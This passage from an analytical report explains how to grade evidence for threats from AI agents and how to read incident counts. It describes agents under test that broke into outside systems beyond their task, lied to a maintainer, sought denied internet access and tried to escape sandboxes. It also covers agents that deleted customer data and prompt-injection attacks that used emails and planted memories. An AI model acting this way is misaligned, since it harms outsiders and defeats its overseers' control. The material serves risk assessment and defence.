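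OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have stressed how unusual the conditions were. OpenAI says its agents ran without the hacking safeguards, system prompts and automatic review used in its products, and that the products' guardrails would have identified the attack as unsafe. In a statement reported by CNN (2026), Anthropic pointed to AISI's "deliberately permissive conditions". AISI says the models it tested are not sold in that configuration, and that there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

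The tasks were also unusual. The agents' job was to hack, and many of OpenAI's agents had problems that could not be solved as intended. Some of AISI's prompts were faulty and led agents to believe, wrongly, that they could succeed only by going beyond the task. Few customers give agents such tasks with the filters switched off. By Kaur's standard, discussed earlier, these inputs do not represent ordinary use, so no rate from these cases should be applied to it.

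The reply is that missing safeguards explain why nothing stopped the agents, but not why they tried. METR found that OpenAI's agents joined the attack while recognising that it was out of scope. In some of AISI's runs, an agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly. Semafor points out that Anthropic's constitution says Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". The filters AISI had switched off were meant to prevent hacking, so their absence does not explain the lies. In October, AISI (2026) published a further investigation on the premise that alignment failures, in which the model does not act as intended and within its limits, had contributed.

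Agents can also face impossible tasks outside hacking tests. In May, during a training run, an OpenAI agent was given an ordinary office task, completing a spreadsheet that depended on linked files it could not open. It tried to get the internet access it had been denied. The Foretellix CTO Blog also notes that on 20 July OpenAI reported misbehaviour by another model during internal use, so the problem also occurred outside evaluations.

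It is still uncertain whether the agents thought their targets were real, and AISI describes the evidence as mixed. The danger to the maintainer was the same either way, but if an agent believed that the maintainer was a character in an exercise, its lies are weaker evidence of how it would treat someone it knew to be real.

The dispute is easier to settle for separate claims than for the cases as a whole.

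| Claim | Support from the three cases |
|---|---|
| An agent under test can break into a real company's systems without being told to | Confirmed by the Hugging Face case |
| Developers and evaluators can rely on their present controls to keep agents under test away from outsiders | Contradicted by all three cases as of October 2026 |
| An agent on sale, with its usual safeguards, attacks outsiders during ordinary work | Weak and indirect |

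The second claim is about testing itself, so nobody can dismiss the evidence against it as artificial. Developers do run powerful agents with reduced safeguards, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. The missing evidence on the third claim would have to come from logs of ordinary use, or from simulated tests with the normal safeguards on. OpenAI's assurance about its guardrails is plausible, but METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, so the assurance should be graded as the developer's own statement.

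### The June 2026 statement

In *Signals in the Noise* (23 June 2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues proposed ways to use openly available information to detect AI systems operating outside human control. They cautioned that they had not validated their methods against real incidents "because none have been confirmed".

Bollinger and colleagues apparently meant that nobody had confirmed a full loss of control, though out of context the sentence sounds as if agents had never misbehaved. They also cite an observatory that had documented hundreds of real-world incidents, and a coding agent that deleted and rebuilt a live system at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025, causing a 13-hour outage. The sentence is still a little too strong, because they present the outage as an example of one way control could be lost.

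Fifteen days after the paper appeared, OpenAI's agents reached the internet, and on 21 July OpenAI publicly confirmed the intrusion. It was the first confirmed case of agents operating outside their developer's control. One of the paper's two threat models is a power-seeking agent that escapes its original environment and acquires resources for itself. OpenAI's agents escaped theirs and took over other people's accounts and computers.

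The match is incomplete because METR found agents pursuing a passing score, not power for its own sake, and because OpenAI regained control. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. The July events therefore confirm a temporary loss of control over agents in a test, but not the severe version, in which nobody can regain control. Both are often called "loss of control", so a grader who updates the June statement has to specify which claim has changed. Later disclosures may change the record again, since OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came out in September with six further reports.

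"None confirmed" also did not mean that none had happened. OpenAI's investigation later found that agents had gained unapproved internet access by 26 May. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) report signs of agent activity on a public web-security service going back to at least 6 March. They also report three attempted hacks of public data providers, the last against an Australian government website on 20 and 21 June, two days before Bollinger and colleagues published. Cable and colleagues link some of the activity to OpenAI's agents but have only moderate confidence in part of their evidence, so these attempts are better graded "reported" than "confirmed".

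Researchers can now try the proposed detection methods on real cases, and a rough check gives mixed results. One of the three methods that Bollinger and colleagues rank highest, collecting conversations that users have shared, would have missed the July events because the agents were working for testers and had no users. Another is to look for unexpected connections to outside systems. AISI did discover its case through unusual outgoing traffic, but it saw that traffic from inside its own network. Cable and colleagues came closer to the original proposal by working from a public service's records, though they published three months after the last attempted hack. So far, these cases support the claim that outsiders can find traces of escaped agents afterwards, but not that they can raise the alarm in time.

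## Combining several sources into one grade

Most threat claims rest on several kinds of evidence, and the results often conflict. A grader can report the grade of the best piece or publish a profile of all the evidence. Each choice leaves something out, as shown by the claim that a crafted email can make an AI assistant leak a company's data.

### The best piece of evidence or a profile

The best evidence for the email claim is a working attack on a commercial product, such as EchoLeak, so the grade is "demonstrated". Grading by the best evidence suits a claim that something *can* happen, but it leaves out much that a company choosing an assistant would want to know. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge in which more than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails to an assistant, trying to make it reveal a secret file,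 and nobody succeeded. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found real phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants.

A profile would list all this evidence but leave readers to weigh it, and some would simply count one success against 6,000 failures. That count would be too reassuring. The failures came from a different assistant, whose model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had trained to resist such attacks. The 6,000 emails are also worth far fewer than 6,000 independent trials. At first the assistant read them in batches, so obvious attacks made it more suspicious of the messages that followed. After about 500 emails, it noted that it was probably facing a security exercise.

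Barracuda's finding is also easy to overrate, because it concerns an attack through an assistant, not a data leak. The hidden instructions in its main sample could make an assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent, so that an employee would open it.

Averaging the grades would be worse than either method, because adding a tabletop exercise to a confirmed incident would lower the average even though the incident is as well documented as before.

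The best format is a headline grade, taken from the strongest evidence that fits the exact claim, with a short profile beneath it. GRADE, the medical system described earlier, can supply a certainty rating. Tests of Microsoft 365 Copilot are only indirect evidence about other assistants, and the two assistants gave inconsistent results, so the entry could be "Demonstrated; no known victim. High certainty for Copilot when tested, low for assistants in general."

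### Which sources count separately

On 3 December 2026 the research group Cato AI Labs disclosed ReLeak, a set of three more email attacks on Copilot. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft had fixed all three by 15 November and that Cato knew of no real attacks. It relies on a single article from another outlet. Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026) gives the same account but attributes the assurance about customers to Microsoft in one place and to Cato in another. Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) covers the research under a headline about a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims".

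A grader who saw only that headline might record an attack in the wild. But all three articles are about the same research, and under Matsuoka's rule second-hand reports do not raise a grade.

ReLeak and EchoLeak are separate findings, but they may not be fully independent. Faisal writes that the same team had exposed a similar flaw a year earlier. Their possible dependence matters less than usual because Microsoft fixed the flaws, which is good evidence that the attacks worked.

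Separate incidents can strengthen a claim that something has happened at least once. Replit's agent deleted a customer's data in 2025, and another agent did the same to PocketOS in April 2026. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) traces the PocketOS report to a post by the company's founder, Jer Crane, who said that three months of customer data had vanished. Suppose a grader thinks each account has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong about the agent's role. If the errors are independent, the chance that both accounts are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, which leaves a 96 per cent chance that at least one is right. If the errors always occur together, perhaps because customers tend to blame the software, that chance is 80 per cent, the same as with one account.

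### Chains of steps

The combined probability is lower when a threat requires several steps, because every step has to succeed. In Matsuoka's main scenario, an instruction lies dormant in many agents until a later message triggers it, and the agents then destroy data. For this to happen, the instruction has to get into the agents and survive, the message has to activate it, the agents need permission to change something valuable, attempts at recovery have to fail, and the attack has to reach many agents.

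Researchers have demonstrated the main mechanisms in laboratories, and parts of the chain have occurred outside them. In July 2025, for example, an attacker got a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, but a syntax error stopped it from running. Matsuoka found no public case up to 5 August 2026 in which the whole chain occurred.

Evidence for each step shows only that the parts are feasible, and a step that works alone may work less well in the chain. Matsuoka counts the whole chain as a confirmed incident only if one real observation covers all the defining steps. There must also be enough evidence to tell whether the cause was the model, its stored context, the surrounding software or ordinary malicious code. A chain's grade can therefore never be higher than that of its weakest step, and it will often be lower.

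Suppose the three steps in a chain succeed at rates of 80, 50 and 30 per cent when tested separately. The success rate for the whole chain depends on how the steps are related.

| Relationship between the steps | What happens in 100 attempts | Whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80 pass the first step, 40 of those pass the second, and 12 of those pass the third | 12% |
| Successes coincide as much as possible | The 30 attempts that pass the third step also pass the other two | 30% |
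| Successes on the second and third steps never coincide | The 30 attempts that could pass the third step are all among the 50 that fail the second | 0% |

Any of these could be realistic. An agent that readily follows planted instructions might fail at every stage, so the successes would coincide. Or the agents with permission to delete data might be run by the operators who screen incoming messages most carefully, so the successes would rarely coincide.

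A chain's success rate cannot exceed the lowest rate for any of its steps. Its minimum is the sum of the step rates minus (n − 1), where n is the number of steps, or zero if that result is negative. Here the calculation is 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3 − 2 = −0.4, so the minimum is zero. If each of the three steps succeeded 90 per cent of the time, the chain would succeed between 70 and 90 per cent of the time. Evaluators can therefore infer something about the chain's rate from high step rates, but very little from moderate ones.

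Multiplying the rates can also be correct when the steps are not independent. If testers measured the second step only in attempts that had passed the first, and the third only in attempts that had passed both, the whole chain would succeed in exactly 12 per cent of attempts in that set-up. A grader therefore has to check which attempts each percentage is based on. Matsuoka cites a study in which researchers planted false memories in AI assistants. One model stored them in up to 99.8 per cent of attempts, and assistants took the intended action in 60 to 89 per cent of evaluations in which they had retrieved the memory. Multiplying those figures would leave out how often the assistants retrieved the memory.

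Even the range from 0 to 30 per cent assumes that all three rates describe the same system under the same conditions. If the third test required human approval and real companies do not, the true rate for that step could be well above 30 per cent, and so could the rate for the whole chain. If the 30 per cent came from 100 runs, the step's true rate even in the test set-up could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 40 per cent. Matsuoka avoids these problems by treating each condition as either met or unmet, and gives no probability for the scenario.

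A test of the whole chain is much better evidence than separate tests of its steps. Matsuoka describes a laboratory study of a shorter chain, in which one message changed an agent's settings, took effect after a restart and spread to other agents. The overall success rate was 63 per cent in 2,250 trials. That shorter chain therefore counts as demonstrated, but the study does not show agents destroying data across many organisations. It also shows why a safeguard against one step may not stop the others, since a filter could block the harmful command while the instruction kept spreading. Isolating the agents in sandboxes stopped the full chain in every set-up tested.

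Later research adds evidence about individual steps but doesn't change the grade of the full scenario. *MemoryDojo* (November 2026) found that a single piece of planted content can influence an agent in later sessions, though the effect varied substantially between memory systems. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) lists several studies of instructions spreading between agents, including one experiment with social posts in which the instructions did not reach a second hop.

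### When to change a grade

When a supplier releases a new model, the grader should keep the old result under the old version's name and mark the new model "not yet tested". Irarrázaval suspects that smaller or less capable models would have done worse in the email challenge, so a company that switched models could not rely on the challenge's result. A new model does not affect the grade of a claim that an incident happened.

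Fixing a flaw changes the grade of a claim about that flaw in the current product, but not necessarily the grade of a broader claim. After Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in May 2025, a grader could reasonably have marked that flaw as closed. But the broader claim that a crafted email can make Copilot leak data should have stayed open, as the ReLeak attacks later showed.

A failed replication should be treated according to how closely it follows the original. If testers repeat an attack with the same model, permissions and instructions and it never works, the original result may have been a mistake or a rare event, so certainty in that result should fall. If they change the system, as in Irarrázaval's challenge, the failure limits how widely the claim applies.

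Claims about safeguards need the same treatment. Matsuoka cites researchers who retested twelve defences for language models, using attacks adapted to each one. More than 90 per cent of attacks succeeded against most of the defences, although the attack success rates originally reported for many of the twelve were near zero. A grader who had lowered a threat's grade because of one of those defences should raise it again.

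Corrections to news reports can be harder to interpret. According to Tom's Hardware, sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent had deleted the Swedish television season, but the broadcaster TV4 investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. Both accounts could be true if the human error was giving the agent access to the server. TV4 may also prefer one explanation to the other. Until someone publishes the server's logs, the grader should record the loss as reported and its cause as disputed, and not use the case as the main evidence for a claim about agents.

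The first real case of a risk raises the grade only for what the case documents. In May 2026, malicious software packages changed the settings of coding agents so that harmful code would run again later. Matsuoka raised that one method of persistence from laboratory evidence to Level C. Ordinary code spread the malware, so the case was not evidence that a model had passed an instruction to other agents.

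Graders should keep every earlier grade, with its date and the reason for any change. A history for the email claim might look like this:

| Date | What became public | Effect on the grade |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | EchoLeak, which Microsoft had already fixed | Demonstrated; this flaw repaired |
| 25 June 2026 | More than 6,000 emails failed to extract a secret from a different assistant | No change; lower certainty for assistants in general |
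| 7 October 2026 | Real phishing emails contained instructions for AI assistants | No change; separate claim about attempted attacks graded "reported" |
| 3 December 2026 | Three ReLeak attacks, all fixed by 15 November | Still demonstrated, now for a later version of Copilot; these flaws repaired |
| 5 December 2026 | A headline called ReLeak a "campaign" | No change; same research |

The history should give the date of each event as well as the date it became public. Microsoft fixed the first ReLeak flaw on 17 September and the last in November, but the public did not learn of them until December. Someone who said in October that Copilot had no such flaws would have been wrong, even though no public evidence contradicted this.

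### Four claims side by side

Three other claims can be compared with the email claim. One is that agents can delete data without an attacker. The evidence for it includes the losses at SaaStr, a Replit customer, and at PocketOS, as well as SC Media UK's report *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. Kumar and colleagues' registry supports the wider claim that agents can do harm without an attacker. It lists 38 records in which a generative AI system acted and no adversary triggered the failure. Of these, 34 involved realized harm, although not all were deletions.

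The claim about governments needs a testable definition of "slow", perhaps taking more than 24 hours to decide whether an AI incident is a national crisis. RAND's exercises in Europe are relevant because officials debated that question instead of responding, but a two-turn game cannot show how many hours the decision would take in a real incident. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is also weak evidence. Three US agencies published guidance on such incidents about three months later, but writing guidance is a different task from responding to an emergency.

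These are the grades as of 5 December 2026:

| Claim | Best evidence | Main weakness | Newest evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a business's data with no attacker involved, and the business loses the use of it | Separate losses at SaaStr and PocketOS | Neither has full independent confirmation | October 2026, but with a disputed cause | Realized harm; high certainty that it can happen |
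| A crafted email makes an AI assistant leak data | Working attacks on Copilot, which Microsoft fixed | No known victim | December 2026 | Demonstrated; high certainty for Copilot when tested, low for assistants in general |
| A dormant instruction triggers destruction by many agents | Laboratory tests of the steps and of a shorter chain | No observation covers the whole chain | November 2026, on one step | Assumed, with the main steps demonstrated; very low certainty |
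| A government responds too slowly to an AI crisis | Officials in European exercises debated whether they faced a crisis | Nothing real was at stake, and nobody measured the response against a deadline | 2026 | Observed in an exercise; low certainty |

The deletion claim gets a higher grade in this table than it would under the sample registration. The registration would grade it "reported loss" because it requires a single incident to meet every condition. This table combines two incidents and covers any business data, not just live databases. Either approach is defensible if the grader chooses it in advance.

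The fourth grade does not rank above or below the others, because it describes officials and not agents.

### Using grades to set priorities

A grade helps set priorities only when combined with an estimate of severity. The evidence for routine deletion is strong, and the damage can be serious but is usually limited, so companies should act now by restricting permissions and keeping backups under a separate account. Email attacks have worked on a widely used product and could expose confidential data. Companies should limit what their assistants can read, and suppliers should search their logs for unnoticed victims. Governments can agree on a threshold for a crisis and then run a timed drill, which would cost little and produce better evidence than another discussion.

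The dormant instruction is the hardest case because it has the weakest evidence and potentially the greatest harm. Suppose a company expects one routine deletion every two years at a cost of €40,000, or €20,000 a year. A dormant instruction that triggered destruction by all its agents at once would cost €50 million. The company only knows that the annual chance of this is between zero and 1 in 500, so the expected loss is between zero and €100,000 a year. It would put routine deletion first if it ranked the threats by grade, but the dormant instruction first if it ranked them by worst case. It doesn't know which order is right, which is a good reason to pay for a test.

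Suppose a €30,000 test on a copy of the company's systems showed that its backups would survive. The company might then reduce its estimate of the highest plausible loss to €10,000 a year and spend its money elsewhere. If the backups failed, it would know what to fix. The test would be a waste if neither result would change what the company does, for instance because separate backups cost only €5,000.

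Matsuoka proposes tests of this kind, in which testers would make one outside safeguard absolute, such as a backup that the agents cannot reach, and then try to get around it. If the safeguard holds, the company can prevent the worst outcome without finding out whether any agent contains a hidden instruction. The backup would also protect the company from routine deletions.

Some known safeguards are easy to adopt but little used. In the laboratory study of spreading instructions, sandboxes stopped the full chain, yet none of the 82 public agent configurations that the researchers could read had them switched on. This suggests that persuading people to use an existing safeguard could sometimes reduce the risk more than further research would, although the survey does not show that all those agents were vulnerable.

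Funders can ask for evidence that each step in a scenario is feasible, and for a test whose result could count against the claim. These requirements guard against people securing a testing budget just by inventing a sufficiently terrible scenario. The dormant instruction meets both. If nobody has demonstrated one of the steps, funders could pay for a small test of that step first.

Graders should also distinguish a low grade that nobody has tried to find better evidence for from one that stayed low after a serious search. A grade of "Assumed; whole chain untested" is a reason to test, but if the grade is "Assumed; whole chain failed in 300 realistic runs", consider spending the next budget on something else, at least until a new model comes out.

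## What incident counts can and cannot show

A grade applies to a single claim, but incidents also reach the public as totals, and many readers take a rising total as proof that agents are getting worse. Three quantities determine the total:

reported incidents = agent runs × incidents per run × chance that someone finds and reports an incident

A run is one task that an agent carries out from start to finish. Only the number of incidents per run shows how often agents go wrong, and calculating it requires more than the total number of incidents. It also requires the number of runs, which statisticians call the denominator. For other rates, the denominator may be the number of users or deployments.

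Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents carry out 10 million database jobs in a year and wrongly delete data in one job out of every 10,000. One in ten of these 1,000 deletions becomes public, which makes 100 reports. The next year there are 200 reports. The table gives three possible explanations for the increase.

| | Jobs | Deletions per 10,000 jobs | Deletions | Share reported | Reports |
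|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Second year, if companies use agents more | 40 million | 0.5 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Second year, if more deletions come to light | 10 million | 1 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Second year, if agents get worse | 10 million | 2 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |

If companies gave agents four times as many jobs, reports of deletions could double even as the rate per job halved. The lower rate would be good news for a company deciding whether to give an agent a particular job, but an insurer would still have twice as many deletions to pay for.

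The chance that an incident is recorded can change quickly because it depends on four steps. Someone has to notice the damage, trace it to an agent and decide to make it public, and then the catalogue's keeper has to find it. If each step follows the previous one half the time, about 6 per cent of incidents enter the catalogue. If each rate rises to 60 per cent, about 13 per cent do, which roughly doubles the count even if agents behave as before.

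Some kinds of failure are more likely to be recorded than others. Customers notice when a deleted database takes a website down, but an agent that reads a file without permission may leave no sign outside a log. An incident catalogue can therefore contain more deletions than unauthorised reads even if the reads are far more common.

### What the registry's percentages measure

Of the 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry, 184 (38 per cent) involve realized harm. Kumar and colleagues attribute this percentage mainly to the mix of ways in which the events became public. The percentage does not measure how often agents cause harm or what share of agent failures are harmful.

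| How the event became public | Records | Realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the registry's harmful cases, 179 come from the 202 attacks and safety failures (field events) and only five from the 285 disclosures and demonstrations. If security researchers published another 285 findings with the same proportion of harm, the share of harmful cases in the registry would fall from 38 to about 24 per cent, even though nothing had changed for people using agents.

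The share of records that involve harm also depends on which records are counted. Kumar and colleagues focus on 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, and 81 of these (24 per cent) involve realized harm. The share is higher in the full catalogue, partly because it includes 44 records about autonomous physical machines that do not use generative AI, and all but one of those involve harm. A machine that crashes is likely to hurt someone or break something, and a crash is hard to hide.

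Even within the group of 336 records, a few prolific sources have a large effect:

| Records included | Realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 336 | 81 | 24% |
| Without the largest source | 81 of 261 | 31% |
| Without the ten largest sources | 67 of 166 | 40% |
| High-confidence records only | 70 of 314 | 22% |

The largest source, an independent research site, contributed 75 records, none of which involved realized harm. The ten largest sources together contributed 170 records, of which 14 did. Leaving these ten out shows how much the share of records with realized harm depends on who happened to publish, but it does not correct that share, because the remaining sources are no more random than the ones removed.

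This dependence also widens the margin of error. If every record were an independent draw, the 24 per cent would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of 20 to 29 per cent. When Kumar and colleagues resampled whole sources instead of single records, the interval was 15 to 38 per cent. Both intervals describe uncertainty within this collection, so neither can be used to estimate the share among all agent failures.

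### The false trend by autonomy

Among the registry's 336 records, the harm share is 8 per cent for assistants, which respond to a user, and 54 per cent for fully autonomous systems. This gap almost disappears when the field events are counted separately, so it does not show that autonomy makes an agent nearly seven times as dangerous.

| Autonomy shown in the event | Harm, all records | Harm, field events | Harm, disclosures and demonstrations | Field events as a share of records |
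|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 | 8% |
| Human approves key actions | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 | 31% |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 | 56% |

Nearly all field events are harmful at both the lowest and highest levels of autonomy, but they make up 8 per cent of the records about assistants and 56 per cent of those about fully autonomous systems. The overall share of records that involve harm at each level closely follows these percentages.

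A grader can work out how much of the gap between assistants and fully autonomous systems comes from this mix by assuming that field events made up 56 per cent of the assistant records as well, and that the share of records showing harm stayed the same within each kind. The assistants' overall share would then be 0.56 × 6/7 + 0.44 × 1/76, or about 49 per cent, and the gap would shrink from 46 percentage points to about six. Because the assistant records include only seven field events, the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

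Kumar and colleagues made a similar adjustment across the full catalogue, giving every level of autonomy the same mix of disclosure classes. The harm shares became 42, 41, 34 and 45 per cent, from least to most autonomous. They also warn against drawing conclusions from these figures, since some groups contain only one or two records.

None of this shows that autonomy is safe. If fully autonomous agents fail more often in real use, they will produce more field events. The mix of records would then be partly a result of autonomy, and adjusting for it would remove a real effect. The registry cannot show whether these agents fail more often because it lacks the number of runs at each level of autonomy. A proper comparison would give agents the same jobs and permissions, vary only whether a human approves their actions, and count the failures in each group.

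### Annual totals

The most quoted count comes from the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). *Responsible AI* (Stanford HAI, 2026), a chapter of the latest edition, gives 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) gives 149 for 2023, so the count rose by about 56 per cent in 2024 and 55 per cent in 2025. Williams and Scurrell call these figures severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the law requires only grave events to be reported.

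The figures come from the AI Incident Database, which covers every kind of AI, so they include fake videos as well as agents that delete data. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the database's totals are continuously updated, including those for past years. A comparison between two years should therefore use totals taken from the same edition on the same day, and allow for the extra time contributors have had to find the older incidents.

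Incident totals depend heavily on the counting method. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the OECD's monitor reached 435 incidents in a single month at the start of 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. The OECD's monitor gathers news automatically and includes hazards, while editors review each entry in the AI Incident Database. The two totals don't contradict each other, but they don't belong in one series.

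Even a fixed collection of articles has no single correct number of incidents. *RiskNet*, a dataset by Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), draws on sources that include 674 million news articles and uses software to identify which articles describe the same event. A strict matching rule counts some events twice, which raises the total, and a loose one merges separate events, which lowers it.

Growth in use is harder to measure than growth in reports. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* reports the rise to 362 incidents alongside the share of organisations that use AI, which had reached 88 per cent. That share cannot serve as the denominator for an incident rate, because a company counts as a user whether its agents do ten jobs a year or ten million, and the share cannot exceed 100 per cent however many more jobs companies give to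 agents.

Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades. NASA runs a voluntary system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others to report safety incidents. The annual total doubled from 13,612 in 1987 to 27,728 in 1990. In a note on data up to 1993, NASA cautions that it cannot specify how its reports relate to the total number of incidents, or be certain that the relationship has stayed the same. The doubling is therefore poor evidence that flying became twice as dangerous.

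NASA also knows of specific biases in its reports. About 96 per cent came from pilots and roughly 3 per cent from controllers, so the database contains many more pilot errors than controller errors. Computers at air traffic control centres were very good at detecting aircraft that strayed from their altitude or track, so those events were overrepresented. Catalogues of agent failures probably have a similar bias towards failures that companies' monitoring tools can detect.

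The FAA, the US aviation regulator, advises against using these reports to determine distributions or trends in general. It still thinks they could be very effective for identifying hazards and the precursors of accidents.

### OpenAI's rising tally

The incident figures reported after the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face are hard to compare because they count different things. In the weeks after the intrusion, OpenAI's staff began to find earlier incidents in the company's logs. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026), a Reuters report of 25 September, describes a tally that kept rising as staff read more of the logs. A day later, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) gave a figure about a thousand times larger. In October, Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI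 Agent Activity* (2026) quoted another Reuters report.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly two dozen, by mid-September | Incidents OpenAI had found, as estimated by one person briefed on the matter | Seetharaman and colleagues |
| More than 15, in two months | Incidents made public by OpenAI, outside researchers or Australia's prime minister | Seetharaman and colleagues |
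| Tens of thousands | Episodes under investigation by OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers, failed attempts included | Mills |
| More than 100, by 1 October | Organisations that OpenAI had informed about incidents | Slashdot |

One incident can affect many organisations, and several incidents can affect the same one. Putting the first and last rows on one graph would therefore misleadingly show incidents quadrupling in a fortnight.

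The rise in OpenAI's own tally is evidence that its staff were searching for incidents. Those they found in September had already happened, so the agents' behaviour that month did not cause the increase. OpenAI also changed its reporting policy in September, promising to lean towards disclosure "even when significance is uncertain". *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first batch of reports under the new policy. Seetharaman and colleagues add that Anthropic, Google and Meta found similar behaviour by their own agents after the Hugging Face case prompted them to look.

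Delays in publication can also distort a graph of incidents. According to Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, OpenAI's agents broke into a government health data portal in June. OpenAI discovered this in August and emailed a general government inbox on 10 September, and Albanese spoke about it publicly on 23 September. A graph by publication date would show the break-in three months late. A graph by date of occurrence would leave it out until someone revised the June figure, and would nearly always undercount incidents in the most recent months.

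Mills's figure best shows why a count needs a denominator. Her sources, most of them unnamed, told her that Anthropic and other companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. The rate would be 5 per cent if 20,000 episodes came from 400,000 runs, but 0.5 per cent if they came from 4 million. Most of the episodes are not known to have caused harm, and some came from tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave.

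Her article also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5 per cent of runs in one test. This rate is more informative than "tens of thousands" because it is for a specific model and behaviour. But the model could not solve the tasks in the test without escaping, so multiplying the rate by the number of jobs that customers give the model would not give a reliable estimate of escape attempts in ordinary use.

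### Why silence is weak evidence

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 jobs in a year and nobody reports a deletion. The company would like to conclude that its agents are safe. Suppose, however, that they wrongly delete data in one job in 1,000, and that each deletion has a 5 per cent chance of producing a report. The chance of a report from any one job is 0.001 × 0.05, or 0.00005, and the chance of a year without reports is:

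(1 − 0.00005)^10,000 ≈ 0.61

Agents that never delete data would also produce no reports, so a year without reports is only about 1.6 times as likely with perfectly safe agents as with agents that delete data about ten times a year. If each deletion had a 90 per cent chance of producing a report, the unsafe agents would have only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of going a year without one. A year without reports would then be excellent evidence that the agents were not deleting data at that rate.

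The quick bound from the section on red-team results needs the same adjustment. With no reported failures, the 95 per cent upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the product of the number of jobs and the chance that a failure is reported. Calculating it therefore requires knowing that chance. For 10,000 jobs, the bound is 0.03 per cent if every deletion is reported, but 0.6 per cent if only one in twenty is.

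The chance that an incident is noticed and reported is probably low in many cases. Seetharaman and colleagues report that outsiders discovered many of the OpenAI incidents, and that in several cases OpenAI did not notice its agents' actions for months. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of the new cases "critical" but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened. If OpenAI can miss a critical incident for that long, a small company with no monitoring team could miss one altogether.

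Companies that know about an incident seldom announce it. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings that US securities law requires from companies. The companies that had supplied or used the AI reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents. The true share may be lower, because the comparison could not include incidents that companies noticed and kept secret.

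A company can make a year without reported incidents more informative by measuring how much its monitoring catches. It could stage 50 harmless deletions on dummy tables, without warning the staff who watch the agents, and count how many they report. A year without reported incidents deserves some trust if staff report 45 of the deletions, but very little if they report five. The exercise measures only whether staff notice and report incidents inside the company, not whether the company would tell the public.

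### What counts do well

An incomplete catalogue can still prove that something happens. Between January 1987 and December 1992, NASA received reports of 29,434 altitude overshoots, in which an aircraft climbs or descends past its assigned height. NASA concludes that at least this many occurred, and probably many more. It notes that such a minimum is often all decision makers need. The deletions at SaaStr and PocketOS are enough to justify separate backups, even though nobody knows how many other businesses have lost data the same way.

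A count of incident reports gives a minimum only if each event appears once and the reports are true. In 1993 NASA received 30,303 reports of 24,348 separate incidents, because two pilots or a pilot and a controller often described the same event. The FAA says nobody investigates most of the reports, so they record what people believe they saw. Even senior pilots often misjudge how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence.

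Overlapping categories can also inflate a count. Kumar and colleagues sorted 451 of their records into ten kinds of security problem and allowed a record to have more than one label, which produced 964 labels. Adding up the category totals would more than double the number of events.

Catalogues are also useful for learning how agents fail. In 82 of the registry's records, an agent acted and no attacker triggered the failure, and harm occurred in 77 of those. Some agents ran destructive commands, and others published material nobody had told them to publish. A company can use such a record to design a test of its own agent without knowing how common the failure is.

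This leads to perhaps the best use of a catalogue, which is to find out what tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, the set of 1,054 test cases mentioned earlier. Its designers combined 17 tools that a user might employ with 62 attacks, each hidden in what a tool returns. The registry distinguishes 12 places where an agent can be vulnerable, and the test cases cover three of them:

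| Where the agent is vulnerable | InjecAgent cases |
|---|---|
| Office assistants | 434 |
| Agents that use a web browser | 434 |
| Coding agents | 186 |
| The other nine, including stored memory, plug-ins and groups of agents | 0 |

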